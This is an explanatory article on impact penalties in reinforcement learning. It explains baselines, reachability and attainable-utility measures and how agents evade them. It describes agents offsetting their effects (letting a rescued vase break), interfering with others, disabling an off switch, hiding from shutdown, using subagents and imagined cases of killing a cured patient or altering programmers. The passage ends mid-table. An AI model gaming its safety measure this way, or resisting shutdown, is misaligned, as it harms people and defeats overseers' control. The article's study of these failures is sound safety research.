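# How agents can evade impact penalties: offsetting, subagents and gaming the measure of side effects

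## What an impact penalty is and how one is calculated

An impact penalty is a term that the designer of an artificial agent subtracts from the agent's reward. The more the agent changes the world, or what it can still achieve there, the larger the penalty. It is meant to prevent side effects, which are changes to the environment that the task did not require and the designer did not want. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Researchers proposed the main versions between 2015 and 2019 and soon began to find ways for an agent to keep the penalty low while the unwanted effect still happened.

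### Why designers penalise impact in general

A reward function scores only what its designer thought of. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) begins with three goals that sound harmless: make paperclips, filter the spam in an account, and cure one person's cancer. A weak system would pursue them roughly as its makers expect. A very powerful one could filter the spam by shutting down the internet, and could cure the cancer by killing the patient, since the cancer cells would die too. Designers usually respond by adding a prohibition, such as a rule against killing anyone. That rule still permits imprisonment, so they add a rule against that, and then one about unhappiness. The list has to grow with the system's power, because a more powerful system has more ways to act.

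Optimisation makes the gaps in such a list of prohibitions more likely to cause harm. An agent that picked plans at random would rarely choose the one harmful plan that the designer forgot to forbid. But if an agent ranks plans by reward and harmful shortcuts score well, those shortcuts will be near the top of its ranking. When a prohibition rules one out, the agent moves on to the best remaining plan, which may well be the shortcut missing from the list.

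*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) splits the ideal reward into a part about the task and a part about the rest of the environment. Designers build an agent for the task, so they anticipate that part fairly well. The environment part is harder to specify because it has to cover everything else that could go wrong. But people have already arranged their surroundings mostly to suit themselves, so much of the environment part concerns what to leave alone, and a penalty on large changes is a crude approximation of it.

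### The vase, the omelette and the general formula

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) uses two examples to distinguish side effects from intended effects. In the first, an agent has to get from A to B as fast as possible, and a vase stands on the shortest path. In the second, an agent has to make an omelette. By default, both agents irreversibly break something. The first agent could go around the vase and arrive slightly later, but the second has to break eggs to complete its task.

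Penalizing irreversible actions works better than banning them, because the agent can still take one when the benefit is large enough. Suppose that breaking any object loses the agent 10 points, a shortcut that breaks a vase saves 2, and making an omelette earns 50. The agent then walks round the vase but breaks the eggs. A flat ban would also protect the vase, but it would forbid the omelette however much it was worth.

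A state is a full description of the environment at one moment. An action is what the agent does in one time step, and doing nothing counts as an action called the no-op. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is the number the agent receives for an action. The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k. With γ = 0.99, one point a hundred steps away counts as about 0.37 points now. The value of a state is the total discounted reward an agent could expect to collect from there by following the best possible policy.

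At each step, Krakovna and colleagues give the agent

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ. The action leads to state sₜ₊₁, which the designer compares with a baseline state, s′ₜ₊₁. The deviation measure d expresses the difference between the two as a number, and β sets how many points of reward the agent loses per unit of deviation.

The agent breaks the eggs only because the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty, since nothing in this formula marks the eggs as permitted. Its behaviour therefore depends heavily on β. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values between 0.1 and 300 for each penalty and kept the one that made the agent behave best. They could do this because their test worlds include a score for what the designer wants. Nobody has such a score outside a test world. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty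 so heavy that the AI does nothing, then reducing it until the AI does something useful. They doubt that this is safe, because the useful range may be so narrow that a single reduction takes the AI from inactivity to dangerous behaviour. They also want to cap the task reward but not the penalty, so that no success at the task could outweigh an enormous impact.

### Three baselines

The starting-state baseline is the state s₀ in which the agent began. The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing (a no-op) in place of the last one.

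A kitchen example illustrates the difference. At the start, a sandwich is on a plate and an intact vase is on a shelf. In step 1, the robot waits while a person eats the sandwich, as she would have done anyway. In step 2, the robot knocks over the vase, and in step 3 it moves away.

| After | Actual state | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
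| Step 1 | sandwich gone, vase whole | sandwich there, vase whole | sandwich gone, vase whole | sandwich gone, vase whole |
| Step 2 | sandwich gone, vase broken | sandwich there, vase whole | sandwich gone, vase whole | sandwich gone, vase whole |
| Step 3 | sandwich gone, vase broken | sandwich there, vase whole | sandwich gone, vase whole | sandwich gone, vase broken |

With the starting-state baseline, the robot incurs a penalty for the sandwich from step 1 onward, although it never touched it. It could avoid that penalty by taking the sandwich away from her, which is called interference. Krakovna and colleagues produced interference in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer and the agent has an unrelated goal. The agent could reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it touched the dish. It took the dish off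 the belt when the penalty combined the starting-state baseline with either relative reachability or attainable utility, two measures defined in the next paragraphs.

The inaction baseline removes the penalty for the sandwich, because the person would also have eaten it if the robot had done nothing. But it still penalizes the robot for the broken vase at every later step, which gives the robot a continuing reason to restore whatever it has changed. This leads to offsetting, where an agent undoes its effects, even one that was the point of its task. The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes the robot for the vase only once, at step 2, and then treats the breakage as part of the background. On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects, so it is usually combined with an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens if the agent does nothing for a number of steps.

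"Doing nothing" can be defined in more than one way. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the actual world with one in which nobody successfully switched the AI on. They imagine sending the activation signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, so that the AI can assign the "off" world a real probability. Later work mostly uses an agent that is present but idle, which is slightly different because even an idle machine can affect the people around it.

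*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) treats the choice of baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to be in good order. The starting-state baseline assumes the world was already in good order when the agent arrived. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way lead to a good outcome, and the stepwise inaction baseline assumes that people keep adjusting to what the agent does.

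### Reachability, and why the simplest measure fails

One natural way to measure damage is to work out how hard it would be to get back. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

reach(x; y) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of γ^N

where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y. If the trip takes ten steps and γ is 0.99, reachability is about 0.90. If the agent can never make the trip, it is 0. With γ set to 1 the formula reduces to the best achievable probability of ever arriving. The unreachability measure (UR) is then

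UR(s; s′) = 1 − reach(s; s′)

Without discounting, the penalty applies only to changes the agent cannot reverse. Discounting extends it to reversible changes, in proportion to how hard they are to reverse.

The weakness is that UR reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the baseline becomes unreachable. Breaking a hundred vases in one action therefore incurs no larger penalty than breaking one. Under the starting-state or the inaction baseline, an agent that has already broken one vase can break the other ninety-nine without any additional penalty.

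The Box environment tests this experimentally. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as part of a suite of small test worlds for studying unsafe behaviour, each with a performance function that the agent never observes. A box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. Pushing it back leaves the agent on the other side of the box, however, so the exact starting arrangement can't be restored on either route. UR therefore equals 1 in both cases, and because the penalties are equal, the agent prefers the shorter route.

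Krakovna and colleagues trained agents there with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, and the agents lost 1 for each move. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the unsafe one, agents with a UR penalty scored 0 under all three baselines, the same as agents with no penalty. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on risks from AI, Krakovna partly concedes that the trap depends on a quirk of box-pushing puzzles, but argues that the quirk reflects a real feature of reversibility, which is that it comes in degrees. A box against a wall can still slide along it, while a box in a corner cannot move at all.

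### Relative reachability

Relative reachability (RR) replaces the single trip back to the baseline with an average over every state in the environment:

RR(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N states x. Each term is how much harder x is to reach from the actual state than from the baseline, or zero if x is no harder to reach.

Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a world containing only two vases, which has four possible states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach two of them (both whole and only the second broken), so undiscounted RR is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three, so RR is 3/4. UR is 1 in both cases.

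The same example shows why RR compares states one by one instead of just counting them. Suppose the second vase is broken in the baseline and the first vase is broken in the actual world. Two states are reachable from each, so the counts are equal. RR is still one quarter, because the state in which only the second vase is broken is reachable from the baseline but not from the actual state.

RR separates small accidents from slightly larger ones very well but barely separates large disasters from larger ones, at least while every state has equal weight. In a world of independent vases, breaking k of them makes a share of 1 − 2^(−k) of all states unreachable. That share is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two, 0.999 for ten, and practically the same for a hundred as for ten. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, perhaps by learning the weights from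 human feedback. They also acknowledge that the exact calculation is infeasible beyond small grid worlds, since it needs the reachability of every state from every other.

RR works in the Box environment. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. The agents took the longer route, which pushes the box to the right, under all three baselines.

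### Attainable utility

Turner and colleagues generalise from reaching states to pursuing goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary rewards, reward functions that serve only to measure impact and play no part in the task. For each of them, attainable utility is the most reward the agent could obtain from a given state if it pursued that reward and nothing else. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues the attainable utility measure (AU) is

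AU(s; s′) = (1/M) · Σᵣ |Vᵣ(s′) − Vᵣ(s)|

where M is the number of auxiliary rewards and Vᵣ(s) is the value of state s under auxiliary reward r.

This assumes that goals overlap. Spilled paint interferes with many goals that require a clean factory floor, and a wrecked machine prevents the factory from making anything that requires it. If goals do overlap, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of arbitrary goals will probably also preserve its ability to pursue the one the designer should have specified, even if nobody has written it down. Turner and colleagues drew their auxiliary rewards at random.

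Their own penalty, attainable utility preservation (AUP), applies to actions and has the stepwise inaction baseline built in:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could collect of auxiliary reward i if it took action a now and pursued i from then on. The agent receives its task reward minus λ · penalty/scale, where λ has the same role as β. The scale is the sum of Qᵢ(s, no-op) over all i, and dividing by it stops the result from depending on the arbitrary size of the auxiliary rewards.

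In most of the test worlds, the episode ends when the agent reaches its goal and earns 1 point. It can collect no auxiliary reward after that, so every Qᵢ for the final move is zero, the penalty equals the scale, and the agent nets 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, this net reward is negative, so the agent never finishes the task.

RR and AU are both instances of what Krakovna and colleagues call a value-difference measure:

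d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Each x is a source of value, Vₓ(s) is how much of x the agent could get from state s, and wₓ is a weight. For RR, the sources are states and their values are reachabilities. For AU, the sources are reward functions. An auxiliary reward that is 1 in one state and 0 in all others makes AU's value equal to RR's reachability of that state, provided the agent cannot collect the reward more than once per episode.

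Neither measure distinguishes good effects from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant with a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The agent running the plant would prefer a reaction that releases a little toxic waste to one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen, and no penalty strength would fix this. Krakovna said on AXRP that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and free of human values. She would include some information about human preferences in the states or the weights, though she is unsure how much easier this is than teaching an agent human values outright.

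### Penalising losses only, or every change

For the function f in the value-difference form, RR as first proposed uses max(d, 0), which penalizes losses of ability but not gains. AUP uses |d|, which penalizes both. Either function works with either measure.

Turner and colleagues use the case of shutdown to defend penalizing an agent for becoming more capable. Suppose that an agent's operators will switch it off unless it acts. Once off, it can collect nothing, so its attainable utilities in the baseline are close to zero. If it hides somewhere in the factory and stays on, all of them rise above the baseline. A decrease-only penalty would be zero for hiding, while an absolute penalty would count the whole increase.

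Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a grid world with an off switch that the agent can disable. Under the inaction baseline, agents with decrease-only versions of RR and discounted AU disabled the switch, while agents with absolute versions left it alone. This evidence is thin because it comes from one toy world, and they report that the pattern does not hold in the interruption test from the Gridworlds suite, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues.

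The absolute version has a drawback too, since it also discourages improvements that people would welcome. For the loopholes, the key point is that |d| adds two penalties, one on losing ability and one on gaining it. An agent that can build another agent can avoid most of the penalty on gains but little of the penalty on losses.

### Twenty billion questions and indexical measures

Armstrong and Levinstein had proposed a measure of another kind, which concerns the condition of the world and not anybody's options. The designer picks an enormous number of unrelated variables, millions or billions of them. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the average night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call the approach "twenty billion questions". For every possible combination v of answers,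 the AI estimates how probable v is if somebody switched it on (X) and if nobody did (¬X), and the penalty is the largest gap:

penalty = the maximum, over all v, of |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) restate this in terms of baselines. They list the features of the actual state and of the baseline state, then take the expected size of the largest difference between the two lists.

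The penalty compares probabilities so that it doesn't count chaotic effects that nobody could predict. Armstrong and Levinstein describe an AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, and so changes who wins. The consequence is large, but nobody could have predicted it from the choice of food, so the two probability distributions stay nearly the same and the penalty stays low. The penalty covers billions of variables because an AI might easily hold one steady while taking over the world, but should find it very hard to hold them all steady at once. Armstrong and Levinstein concede that an AI already in control could set every variable to its expected value. The penalty therefore has to deter a takeover before it happens.

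Naiff and Goel call RR and AU indexical measures, because both depend on what this particular agent could do. If a robot loses its legs, RR and AU register a large loss even if nothing else in the room has moved. Neither measure directly includes the abilities of a second robot standing in the room with a hammer. Armstrong's example of a non-indexical measure, in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, is twenty billion questions. It counts a change in the air pressure in Dhaka the same whoever caused it, but a machine that could change the pressure and has not yet done so adds nothing to the penalty.

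### What counts as a loophole

An agent exploits a loophole in an impact penalty when it lowers its measured impact without reducing the impact that mattered. Harm can also occur without a loophole. If β is too low, the agent breaks the vase despite the penalty. If the measure gives one broken vase and a hundred the same score, as UR does, breaking the other ninety-nine adds nothing to the penalty.

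An agent can benefit from evading the penalty without reducing it to zero. Almost any useful work has some measured impact, so an evasive plan only has to score lower than the straightforward way of doing the task, as Armstrong points out in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. Indexical measures have a specific weakness, which is that an agent can change its score by restricting its own future actions without changing anything else. Armstrong and Levinstein warned that an AI might think of a loophole its designers had missed. They thought careful analysis would make this less likely, but cautioned that people stop patching a scheme when they run out of objections to it, which can happen well before it is safe.

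Turner and colleagues made resistance to such tricks one of their test criteria. An agent should have no incentive "to artificially reduce the measured penalty". Their example is a factory robot that builds a car and immediately takes it apart. The robot keeps its reward for the car, and taking the car apart brings the measured deviation back towards zero without making anyone safer. Other loopholes hide a harm rather than destroy a benefit, but they work the same way.

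## Undoing an effect to lower the penalty: the vase on the conveyor belt

Offsetting does the most damage in tasks where the agent must prevent something that would otherwise happen. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) built a small test world for such a task, the Vase environment, in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*. A conveyor belt moves a vase one cell to the right after each action the agent takes, and the vase breaks when it falls off the end. The agent earns 50 points for pushing the vase off the belt to safety, which it does by stepping down into the vase's cell. Every episode lasts 20 steps, and the agent loses no points for moving. A separate safety score, which the agent never observes, is 50 if the vase ends up whole and 0 if it ends up broken.

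Suppose the penalty uses the inaction baseline, in which the agent does nothing and the vase breaks. An intact vase on the floor then counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode, so the agent keeps losing points for having done its job. The agent gets the 50 points only once and keeps them whatever happens to the vase later. Its best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward, and put the vase back so that it breaks.

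### Why no penalty strength fixes it

Suppose β is 3 and the deviation is 0.4 for each step the vase is off the belt and zero otherwise. The agent then loses 1.2 points for each step the vase is off the belt. It needs two moves to push the vase off, which leaves 18 steps.

| Plan | Task reward | Steps with a penalty | Total penalty | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never touch the vase | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
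| Take it off and leave it safe | 50 | 18 | 21.6 | 28.4 |
| Take it off, put it back after 2 steps | 50 | 2 | 2.4 | 47.6 |

The return probably takes more than two steps, since the agent has to walk round the vase to push it back from the other side. If it takes six steps, the penalty is 7.2 and the net is 42.8, which is still far better than leaving the vase on the floor.

In this example, no value of β is both high enough to deter damage and low enough to permit the task. If p is the penalty per step (β times the deviation), leaving the vase safe nets 50 − 18p, and putting it back on the belt, where it breaks, nets 50 − 2p. Putting it back is better by 16p, so any penalty favours it, and a heavier penalty favours it more. Once p passes 25 (a β of 62.5 here), the penalty for even the brief rescue exceeds the reward, so the agent leaves the vase on the belt and it still breaks.

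This result depends on the agent receiving the whole reward at once. If it instead received about 2.8 points for each of the 18 steps that the vase spent safe, it would gain 1.6 points per step after subtracting the penalty, and would lose that gain by putting the vase back. Flo, who summarised a later post by Krakovna for the *Alignment Newsletter*, writes that an agent rewarded only while the task stays done has less reason to undo the task but can still undo other effects, for example by closing a door it left open.

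### What the trained agents did

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents with tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state and corrects them by trial and error. One of their penalties added up how far the horizontal and vertical positions of the agent and the vase differed from the baseline. With the inaction baseline, this penalty produced the two failures that the arithmetic predicts. Below a certain β, the agent took the vase off the belt and put it back, which they called "overcompensation". Above that β, it left the vase alone. A variant that counted only the vase's position gave similar results, so including the agent's position did not cause the failures.

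RR with the inaction baseline saved the vase. So did every penalty with the starting-state baseline, because the vase is whole in the starting state. The scores settled slightly below 50 only because the agents still made some exploratory moves.

These were averages over five runs. For the revised paper, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the team ran a larger comparison: 10,000 episodes per run, 20 random seeds, and UR, RR and AU each combined with the three baselines. No measure led to offsetting with the starting-state baseline or the stepwise inaction baseline (which accepts the safe vase as background one step after the rescue). With the inaction baseline, the outcome depended on two details of the measure:

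| Inaction baseline | Undiscounted | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Penalizes losses only | vase stays safe | agent puts the vase back |
| Penalizes losses and gains | agent puts the vase back | agent puts the vase back |

Since the researchers had tuned β separately for each penalty, a badly chosen β is an unlikely explanation for the offsetting.

They designed the belt to provoke this behaviour, and in the first version of the tests they calculated the penalties with full knowledge of the environment. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often offsetting would occur elsewhere, but they show that an ordinary learning algorithm discovers it without anyone suggesting it.

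### Why one version of relative reachability leaves nothing to undo

A world with two states, "vase whole" and "vase broken", is enough to explain the pattern. Late in the episode, the vase in the baseline has already fallen, so the agent can reach only "broken" from there. In the actual state the vase is safe, and the agent can reach both. If breaking the safe vase would take ten steps and γ is 0.99, the discounted reachability of "broken" from that state is about 0.904.

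| RR in the two-state example | Undiscounted | Discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 0 | 0.048 |
| Losses and gains | 0.5 | 0.548 |

In the undiscounted, losses-only version, the agent gets no penalty for rescuing the vase, because it could still break the vase and so has lost no options. Putting the vase back therefore doesn't lower the penalty.

Discounting changes this because the agent would need time to break the vase. In the baseline the vase is already broken, while in the actual world the agent is ten steps away from breaking it, and the measure counts that delay as a loss. The loss is small, about 2.6 points over 18 steps with β = 3, but moving doesn't reduce the agent's reward in this environment, so it can avoid most of the penalty without giving anything up. Subtracting one point per move, as in the Box environment, would probably be enough to stop the offsetting. Krakovna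 and colleagues had expected discounted RR to cause offsetting if γ was low and the episodes were long, since the penalty would then build up.

The versions that also penalize gains have a much larger problem, which a small penalty for moving would not solve. When the agent saves the vase, it gains access to every state in which the vase is whole, and an absolute measure counts all of that access as impact. With β = 3, the undiscounted version deducts 27 points over 18 steps.

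This happens because an absolute difference is the same in both directions, so "whole" deviates from "broken" as much as "broken" deviates from "whole". An agent that prevents an event that would happen by default therefore incurs the same penalty as an agent that causes the event in a world where it would not have happened. For example, saving a vase that was about to break is penalized as much as smashing a safe one. Under the inaction baseline, the agent can then cancel the penalty for saving the vase by letting it break after all.

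Undiscounted, losses-only RR avoids offsetting beyond this example, at least in a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result. Any state the agent can reach after an action was already reachable before it, because the agent could take that action and carry on from there. The set of reachable states can therefore never grow. This means that effects the agent can reverse carry no penalty, and no later action can reduce the penalty for permanently cutting off states.

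The price of leaving gains unpenalized is the one that appeared in the off-switch test, where agents with losses-only RR disabled the switch.

### Sushi on the same belt

The Sushi environment shows why designers can't simply adopt the starting-state baseline to prevent offsetting, even though it looks like the simplest solution. The baseline requires no simulation of what would have happened, and every penalty that used it saved the vase.

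In the first version of Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, Sushi used the same grid and belt, but the object was a dish of sushi instead of a vase, and a person at the end of the belt would eat it. The only other change was that taking the object off the belt earned nothing instead of 50 points. The safety score was 50 if the person got to eat and 0 if not.

A penalty that compares states gives the same numbers in both worlds, because the grid represents a fallen vase and an eaten dish in the same way, as an object that has reached the end of the belt and can't come back. People want the agent to prevent the fall and allow the meal, but the penalty doesn't include that preference.

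| Penalty | Baseline | Vase | Sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR (undiscounted, losses only) | inaction | saved | eaten |
| RR (undiscounted, losses only) | starting state | saved | taken off the belt |
| Distance | inaction | broken | eaten |
| Distance | starting state | saved | taken off the belt |
| Difficulty of returning to the start | starting state | saved | taken off the belt |

Agents with the starting-state baseline always took the object off the belt, which was right for the vase but was interference with the sushi. Agents with the distance penalty and the inaction baseline always ended up with the object at the end of the belt, which was right for the sushi but wrong for the vase. Only RR with the inaction baseline did well in both worlds. It assigned no penalty to either outcome, so the agent's behavior depended only on the task reward.

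An agent with no preference also has no reason to repair its mistakes. In a small fraction of the Sushi episodes, the agent happened to take two steps down at the start, which pushed the dish off the belt. It left the dish there because it could still reach the baseline state and so incurred no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggested that discounted RR, or a goal unrelated to the belt, might fix this. But in later tests, discounted RR with the inaction baseline was one of the penalties that led agents to put the vase back, since a penalty strong enough to make the agent return a customer's sushi also gives it a reason to return the vase.

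The revised paper did add an unrelated goal to Sushi, the sushi restaurant described earlier, partly because agents had trouble learning in a world without any reward. RR and AU with the starting-state baseline still led to interference there. UR with the same baseline did not, but this is hardly a point in its favour, because the agent could never get back to the starting state in the revised world. UR therefore stayed at its maximum whatever the agent did, and amounted to a fixed penalty for each step.

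Outside the grid, the starting-state baseline would make an agent resist every lasting change, including changes that people make deliberately. Naiff and Goel drop it from consideration for this reason. They are also wary of the inaction baseline over long periods. An agent might have made a large change because its task justified it, or before anyone gave it an impact penalty. The inaction baseline then pushes the agent to reverse the change regardless of the harm, even though people may have made decisions that rely on it.

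### The cured patient

The same incentive looks much worse when the task is to save a life. The earliest statement of this worry appears to be in *Low impact*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He imagines asking a very capable AI to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. The cure would cause a large drop in the number of deaths. If the AI tracks the global death rate, it can cancel that change by killing enough people to keep the annual rate constant.

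The example also works for a single patient. Suppose she would die within a year without treatment, and the AI cures her. After that year, she is dead in the inaction baseline, so her survival counts as impact for as long as she lives. An agent that has already collected its reward for the cure can lower its penalty by making sure she dies when she would have without treatment.

The Arbital entry specifies the penalty behind its example. It is proportional to

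E[ ‖(o | π₀) − (o | πₖ)‖ ]

where π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, πₖ is the policy under evaluation, o is the outcome, and the bars stand for a distance between outcomes. This is an inaction baseline combined with a symmetric measure, the same pairing that failed with the vase. The entry also treats the cure as a requirement: the AI has to cure cancer and, subject to that, keep its impact to a minimum. It can't respond to a heavy penalty by declining the task, as the agent on the belt could, so offsetting is the main way left to lower its score.

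Who would be at risk depends on how the distance is measured. If the measure counts only total deaths, anyone's death would offset the cure. If it tracks individuals, it protects bystanders, because killing someone who would otherwise have lived increases the distance, but it doesn't protect the cured patient, whose death would bring the world closer to the baseline.

Undiscounted RR that penalizes only losses gives the agent no reason to kill her, because the cure goes unpenalized insofar as the agent could still cause her death. This at least separates the ability to cause a bad outcome from the incentive to cause it, which the symmetric distance fails to do.

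Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, whose manuscript is dated 2015, has both ingredients of the offsetting problem, an inaction baseline and a symmetric measure. One of its opening examples is curing a person's cancer. Its list of known issues omits offsetting, though it covers loopholes in general, an AI that modifies its own method of estimating probabilities, and the combined effect of many low-impact AIs.

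#### Interfering with people's reactions

Killing the patient is only the most extreme way to bring the world back to the baseline. After a cure, people notice that they are well again, hospitals lose income and the population grows. An AI with a symmetric penalty has a reason to suppress each of these effects, because they are deviations from a world without the cure. In the Arbital entry's example, an AI that has to paint every car pink might interfere with people's eyesight so that they don't see the new colour. It might also alter its programmers so that they do whatever they would have done if it had never acted.

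This is also interference, and it happens because the inaction baseline protects only what people would have done anyway, not their reactions to what the agent has done. The Sushi environment could not reveal this problem because its customer does the same thing whether or not the agent is active.

The Arbital entry points out that a more intelligent AI gains new ways to offset its effects, such as editing people's brains so that they don't notice a change. It also describes an AI that is given the task of making a dangerous AI less likely, then cancels its own success by building machines that might randomly produce one. A test on a weak agent might miss this problem, because an agent that can't yet do such things will look well behaved even if its penalty would reward them.

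### Exempting the intended effect

An obvious fix is to stop penalizing whatever follows from completing the task, including the patient's survival and her family's relief, but the Arbital entry objects that this permits too much. If the AI paints the cars with microscopic machines that keep copying themselves, the spread of those machines also follows from completing the task. The difference between this and people noticing the colour is that people are happy for the colour to be noticed but not for the machines to spread. A designer who could specify that distinction in general would not need an impact penalty.

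The entry considers exempting only the typical consequences of a task from the penalty, which would avoid referring to human values. For example, most ways of painting a car pink lead people to notice the colour, so that effect would be exempt, while very few lead to self-copying machines, so those would be penalised. But a typical amount of damage is sometimes too much. An AI that shuts down a nuclear plant should prevent a radiation leak even if such shutdowns usually cause one. A more modest option is to list a few permitted consequences, such as more people being alive and using more resources, and penalise everything else. That seems workable for a narrow task, though the designer must still list the good effects, which may be far fewer than the possible harms.

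Armstrong and Levinstein offer a different approach, which changes the comparison instead of the list. Suppose that an AI gives stock-market advice and that its owners promise to make an announcement, A, if their fortune has grown tenfold within a year. The designer then compares only worlds in which they make the announcement:

penalty = the maximum, over all v, of |P(v | X, A) − P(v | ¬X, A)|

This is the "twenty billion questions" penalty with the condition A added on both sides. The baseline is now a world in which the owners got rich through random advice and luck. Being rich is no longer a deviation, so the AI has no reason to make them poor again. The condition was meant to let a low-impact AI do something useful, but it also appears to remove the incentive to offset. For the cured patient, the baseline would be a world in which she recovered without the AI and went on living.

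The comparison only works if success without the AI is reasonably likely. In one version of the stock example, the AI picks one of a thousand stocks, and a random choice would have found the best one with probability 1/1000. Individual patients sometimes recover unexpectedly, but a cure for all cancers would not appear by luck, and a world in which it did would be a very strange baseline to imitate. On the conveyor belt, only the agent can save the vase, so P(A | ¬X) is zero and the formula is undefined.

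Armstrong and Levinstein describe a case in which nobody could succeed by luck, where an asteroid is on course for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI would refuse to aim the laser, since saving the planet is an enormous impact. They therefore split the job between two AIs, Alice and Bob, who each calculate one coordinate of the aim. Each cares only about worlds in which the other stayed switched off. In those worlds the laser has only one correct coordinate and misses, so a correct answer has little impact. Both AIs are actually on and give correct answers, so the laser hits the asteroid.

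Neither AI has a reason to offset the rescue, because no rescue takes place in the worlds it cares about. But this works only if the two never meet. If Alice and Bob were mobile robots, each would see that the other was active but would have to act as if it were not. Armstrong and Levinstein expect the robots' behaviour to become undefined at that point, and doubt that the robots would keep aiming the laser.

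## Comparing one action at a time, and the delayed effects this misses

Under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent gains nothing by putting a rescued vase back on the belt. It incurs the penalty for each change once, when it makes the change, and can't remove that penalty by undoing the change later.

Suppose the numbers are the same as before (a β of 3 and a deviation of 0.4) and the measure covers only the vase. When the agent pushes the vase off the belt, it loses 1.2 points, because the baseline is a world in which it stood still and the vase stayed on the belt. One step later, the baseline branches off from a world in which the vase is already on the floor. If the agent now stands still, the actual state matches the baseline, and the penalty is zero from then on. If it puts the vase back, it makes a second change and loses another 1.2 points. The agent therefore nets 48.8 points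 if it leaves the vase safe and 47.6 if it puts it back.

If the penalty for each change is p points, the agent scores 50 − p for leaving the vase safe and 50 − 2p for putting it back. A heavier penalty therefore strengthens the incentive to leave it safe, whereas with the inaction baseline it strengthened the incentive to put it back. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the penalty for an action arrives in the same step as the reward for it, so the agent can't collect the reward first and reduce the penalty afterwards.

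The drawback is that the penalty is always zero for a step in which the agent does nothing. As Armstrong points out in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, an agent that has built another agent can stand still while the other one acts. An agent can also stand still while gravity or a conveyor belt produces the effect.

### Harm that arrives after the comparison

Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. The fall takes three steps, and the measure records only whether the vase is whole.

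| Time | Actual state | Stepwise inaction baseline | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | whole, in the air | whole, in the agent's hand | 0 |
| 1 step later | whole, in the air | whole, in the air | 0 |
| 2 steps later | whole, in the air | whole, in the air | 0 |
| 3 steps later | broken | broken | 0 |

The agent destroys the vase without penalty. When it lets go, the vase is still whole in both the actual world and the baseline, and by the time the vase breaks, the baseline already includes the fall.

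RR and AU do better with this drop because they measure what the agent can still bring about. Once the agent releases a vase it can't catch, it can no longer reach any state with the vase back on its shelf, so RR counts the loss immediately. The conveyor belt is harder because an agent that puts a vase on a moving belt could still take it off during the next few steps, so it has not yet lost any options. It then stands still until the vase falls off the end, and standing still never differs from the baseline.

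### Inaction rollouts

The usual repair is to compare where the two states are heading. From the actual state, the designer simulates what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, and does the same from the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues reduce each simulated future to a rollout value:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · Vₓ(s⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state that follows from s after k steps of doing nothing, and k runs from 0 upwards without end. Vₓ is the same value as before, such as the reachability of state x. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the rollout value is an average of Vₓ over the simulated future in which nearer steps count for more. The deviation measure then uses rollout values in place of values:

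d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(RVₓ(s′) − RVₓ(s))

For the dropped vase, let V be 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. At the moment of release, the two rollouts look like this:

| Steps of doing nothing (k) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V, starting from the actual state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
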